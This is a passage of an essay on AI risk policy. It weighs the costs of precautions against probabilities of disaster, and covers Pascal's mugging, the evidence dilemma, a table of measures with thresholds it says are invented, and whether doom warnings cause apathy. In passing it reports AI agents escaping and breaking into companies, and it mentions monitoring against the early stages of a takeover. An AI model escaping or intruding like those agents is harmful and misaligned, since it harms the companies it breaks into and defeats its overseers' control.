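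*p* > *C*/(*rL*)

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a precaution costs $50 billion and removes 10% of the expected loss. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion, about a third of what the American economy produces in a year, the precaution is worth taking when the probability is above

50 billion/(0.1 × 10 trillion) = 5%

If the disaster would cost $100 trillion, close to the world's annual output, the threshold falls to 0.5%. To use this rule, a person only needs to know whether the probability is above the threshold. A commenter on Hanania's article similarly wrote that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies.

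The probability has to be for the same loss that is being weighed. Many disasters would cost $10 trillion without killing everyone, so someone who thinks extinction nearly impossible may still think a loss of that size quite likely. It also has to be the probability if nobody takes the precaution. Another commenter pointed out that some optimistic forecasters probably expect governments to step in. If so, using their low estimates as a reason not to step in would be like cancelling a flood barrier because of a forecast that assumed the barrier would be built.

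The formula also applies to people who refuse to estimate the probability, because their decisions imply a range for it. A government that accepts the first set of figures but rejects the $50 billion precaution is acting as if the probability were below 5%. Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen of Marginal Revolution, describes people who say that nobody can predict anything about AI and conclude that "it'll be fine". If the future is that uncertain, "fine" is no better supported than "doomed".

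This reply is limited because we can infer a probability from someone's choice only if we know what they think about the other quantities. Someone who rejects the precaution may believe that disaster is quite likely but that the precaution wouldn't work.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government has to give reasons to the people it restricts, though they don't object to a company acting on its own guess. In their view, the state shouldn't limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". That is a strong objection to banning something because one researcher puts the probability of the danger at 10%.

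But the belief that AI is safe enough to develop without restrictions is controversial too, and the people it exposes to risk have not agreed to it. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford who distrusts the forecasts of doom, told The Irish Times that the people carrying most of the risk are not the ones making the decisions. She compared the decision-makers to the bankers of the 2008 financial crisis, because they are gambling with other people's lives more than their own. The better answer to Narayanan and Kapoor is to justify rules with evidence anyone can examine, such as the break-ins of 2026 and test results, rather than personal estimates of probability.

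### Where the rule breaks down

The formula gives absurd results when the loss has no limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky described this problem in 2007 and called it *Pascal's mugging*. In Nick Bostrom's later version, an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a much larger reward the next day. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. But however small a chance Pascal gives that the mugger will keep his promise, the mugger can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet looks like a good bet.

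Extinction can have the same effect as the reward. As *L* grows, *C*/(*rL*) shrinks towards zero, and almost any probability eventually justifies almost any expense, even when *L* is far from infinite. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. At that value, the deaths of eight billion people make *L* about $100,000 trillion, and the threshold for the $50 billion precaution falls to about 1 in 200,000. Counting all the people who might live in the future would lower it much further. At such thresholds, governments would struggle to justify spending nothing on defence against alien invasion, which Narayanan and Kapoor give as an example of a danger that governments rightly ignore.

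Treating extinction as an unlimited loss doesn't consistently favour caution. A more capable AI might help to prevent a pandemic or deflect an asteroid, and AIRO's forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5% by 2050. If any tiny chance of preventing extinction justifies any sacrifice, it could justify speeding up AI development as easily as stopping it.

One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, and another is to put a ceiling on *L*. Both are somewhat arbitrary, but either one blocks Pascal's mugging. Neither helps a sceptic much if the chance of disaster is 1% or more. Homeowners sensibly insure against fires that are less likely than that in any given year. To dismiss AI risk as Pascal's mugging, a critic first has to show that the probability is tiny, which is what the dispute over the estimates is about.

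Nobody knows *r* either. A precaution can even make things worse, for example if the most careful developers stop and the careless ones take the lead. Suppose a measure is equally likely to remove 20% of the expected loss or to add 10% to it. On average it removes 5%, so if it costs $50 billion and the possible loss is $10 trillion, it is worth its cost only when the probability of disaster is above 10%. Someone who considered only the good outcome would put that threshold at 2.5%. If the measure added to the expected loss on average, no probability of disaster would justify it.

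The cost *C* should also include whatever people lose by waiting. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down its nuclear reactors and electricity became more expensive. The economist Matthew Neidell and two colleagues estimated that more people died because they could not afford enough heating than died from the accident. If waiting meant that an AI found a cure for a common cancer a year later, more people would die too, although nobody could identify which ones.

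### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report calls it an *evidence dilemma* when governments have to decide before the facts are clear. Rules based on weak evidence may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but strong evidence may come too late for any rule to work. Narayanan and Kapoor accept both halves of the dilemma and write that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, "it may be too late".

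Waiting doesn't always make things clearer, either. Soon after METR's November report on Anthropic's doubled pace, OpenAI published richer data about its own research and found only a small increase on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones. The companies may be moving at different speeds, or one of the measurements may be misleading. A minister who had waited for METR's report before deciding would still not have a clear answer.

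In 2025 Rishi Bommasani and 19 co-authors, among them Arvind Narayanan, published *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* in *Science*. They wanted governments to base AI rules on evidence and to make rules that produce more of it, for example by encouraging tests before release and protecting outside researchers who look for faults. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which cites their paper, argues that NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, should find out what researchers agree on.

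Earlier that year, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that such calls can lead governments to regulate only what researchers have already proved, and so to neglect risks that are hard to study. They agree that policymakers need evidence. But they point out that people demanded better evidence in order to delay regulation and protect the tobacco industry around 1965 and the fossil fuel industry around 1985.

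The history is a good reason to ask who is demanding more proof and what would satisfy them. It is weaker as an argument about extinction, as is Baum's comparison with tobacco. Scientists had already counted the deaths from smoking, but nobody has proof that AI could wipe out humanity, so someone who asks for it may be stalling or may sincerely be unconvinced.

In practice the two papers recommend similar things. Casper and colleagues argue that regulation should first aim to find, study and debate the risks, and they list 15 goals that would help. They found that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US could all do substantially more. These measures ease the dilemma because they are useful even to a government that is undecided about the danger. But a government must still decide how strong the evidence has to be before it does something expensive.

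### Precautions in order of cost

If an alarm turns out to be false, people have lost whatever they gave up for the precaution. Compulsory incident reporting would require little, mostly staff time and some embarrassment. Independent audits, which some states are writing into law, would cost more and expose companies to leaks. A government review before release would delay every powerful model by a month or two, including the harmless ones. Limits on open-weight models would most affect small companies and researchers who can't afford to build their own, so Narayanan and Kapoor use them as an example of a rule that needs an unusually good explanation. A halt in development would require the largest sacrifice and be the hardest to enforce against rivals working in secret.

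The figures below are invented. They only show how far the threshold can move from one measure to another.

| Measure | Cost | Share of expected loss removed | Threshold if the loss is $10 trillion | Threshold if the loss is $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory incident reporting | $0.2 billion | 1% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Independent audits | $2 billion | 2% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Government review before release | $40 billion | 5% | 8% | 0.8% |
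| Worldwide halt for a year | $1.5 trillion | 20% | 75% | 7.5% |

On these figures, someone who gives a $100 trillion disaster a 1 in 200 chance should support reporting and audits but oppose the review and the halt, while someone who gives it a 10% chance should support all four. They can therefore disagree about the probability and still vote for the same audit bill. Their main dispute is about the halt, where a wrong decision either way would be very expensive.

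The cheap measures would also help with smaller disasters. A rule requiring OpenAI to report each escape by its agents would have helped the companies those agents broke into, even if AI never threatens anyone's life. Several years of reports would also give forecasters incidents to count.

Supporters of a halt would respond to the table by saying that $100 trillion is far too low a value for the human species, and that small measures remove almost none of the risk from a superintelligence. Both claims could be true. But the first repeats the mugger's argument unless they can also show that the probability is more than tiny, and the second depends on a forecast about a machine that doesn't exist yet.

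### Can the warnings do harm?

Warnings are easy to make, but they may do harm. Huang called Hinton's warnings harmful and questioned whether frightening the public was useful, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). Pinker has made the case more carefully. When critics attacked the chapter on existential threats in *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker (2019) explained in *a response from steve pinker to salons hit piece on enlightenment now* that a disputed passage was there to introduce "fatalism and its dangers". He thinks people who believe the world is finished will stop trying to save it.

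The Irish Times began its article with a joke along these lines, asking why anyone should pay into a pension if AI may kill everybody by the next World Cup. Someone who fully accepts a 10% chance of extinction should still save, because they have a 90% chance of needing the money. Even people who believe Hubinger would be wrong to become fatalistic, but some might anyway.

The evidence that warnings cause apathy is weak. The 2013 survey that Pinker relied on can't show this, and experiments on other topics suggest the opposite. In 2015 the psychologist Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers on frightening messages, many of them about health. On average the messages changed people's attitudes and behaviour in the intended direction, and they worked better when they included advice on what to do. The researchers found no conditions under which fear backfired. The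 result may not fully apply to AI, because few people can do anything about a superintelligence as directly as a smoker can stop smoking.

In September 2026, in the week after Coxon resigned, large numbers of Americans told Politico's pollsters that AI development should pause, and politicians called for hearings. Answering a poll requires no sacrifice, so the result doesn't prove that anyone would make one. But the public's reaction is hard to reconcile with the idea that talk of doom makes people give up.

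Pinker also argues that talk of doom does nothing to deal with the dangers he takes seriously, such as cyberattacks. The science policy expert Jack Stilgoe, quoted in Prospect, similarly worries that rules for a "future fantasy" will distract governments from "the technology in front of us". Freitas-Groff (2018), in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, shares the worry about resources but says that it begs the question, because money spent on a danger is wasted only if the danger isn't serious. Freitas-Groff thought that even a small risk would justify a modest amount of work.

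Some projects to prevent an AI takeover compete with ordinary security work more than others do. Better sandboxes and monitoring protect people from both ordinary break-ins and the early stages of a takeover. A mathematical theory of how a superintelligence would reason does much less for a hospital worried about hackers. Critics who complain about diverted effort would have a stronger case if they named the projects they object to.

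The clearest harm from a false alarm is that people stop listening. An episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), based on Alexander's blog, describes a doctor whose patient wants to take 100 mg of an experimental drug. The doctor advises against it because nobody knows whether it is safe, but the patient takes it anyway and is fine. If this happens again at each higher dose, the doctor will have been wrong every time before the patient reaches a dangerous dose, and the patient will have learned to ignore him.

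The doctor's caution was reasonable at every step, since an untested dose can be worth refusing even when it is probably harmless. But the patient also learned something from each safe dose, and a doctor who sounds equally alarmed every time gives him no way to tell which warning matters. The doctor would do better to say at the start that 100 mg will probably be fine, and to name the symptoms that should make them both stop.
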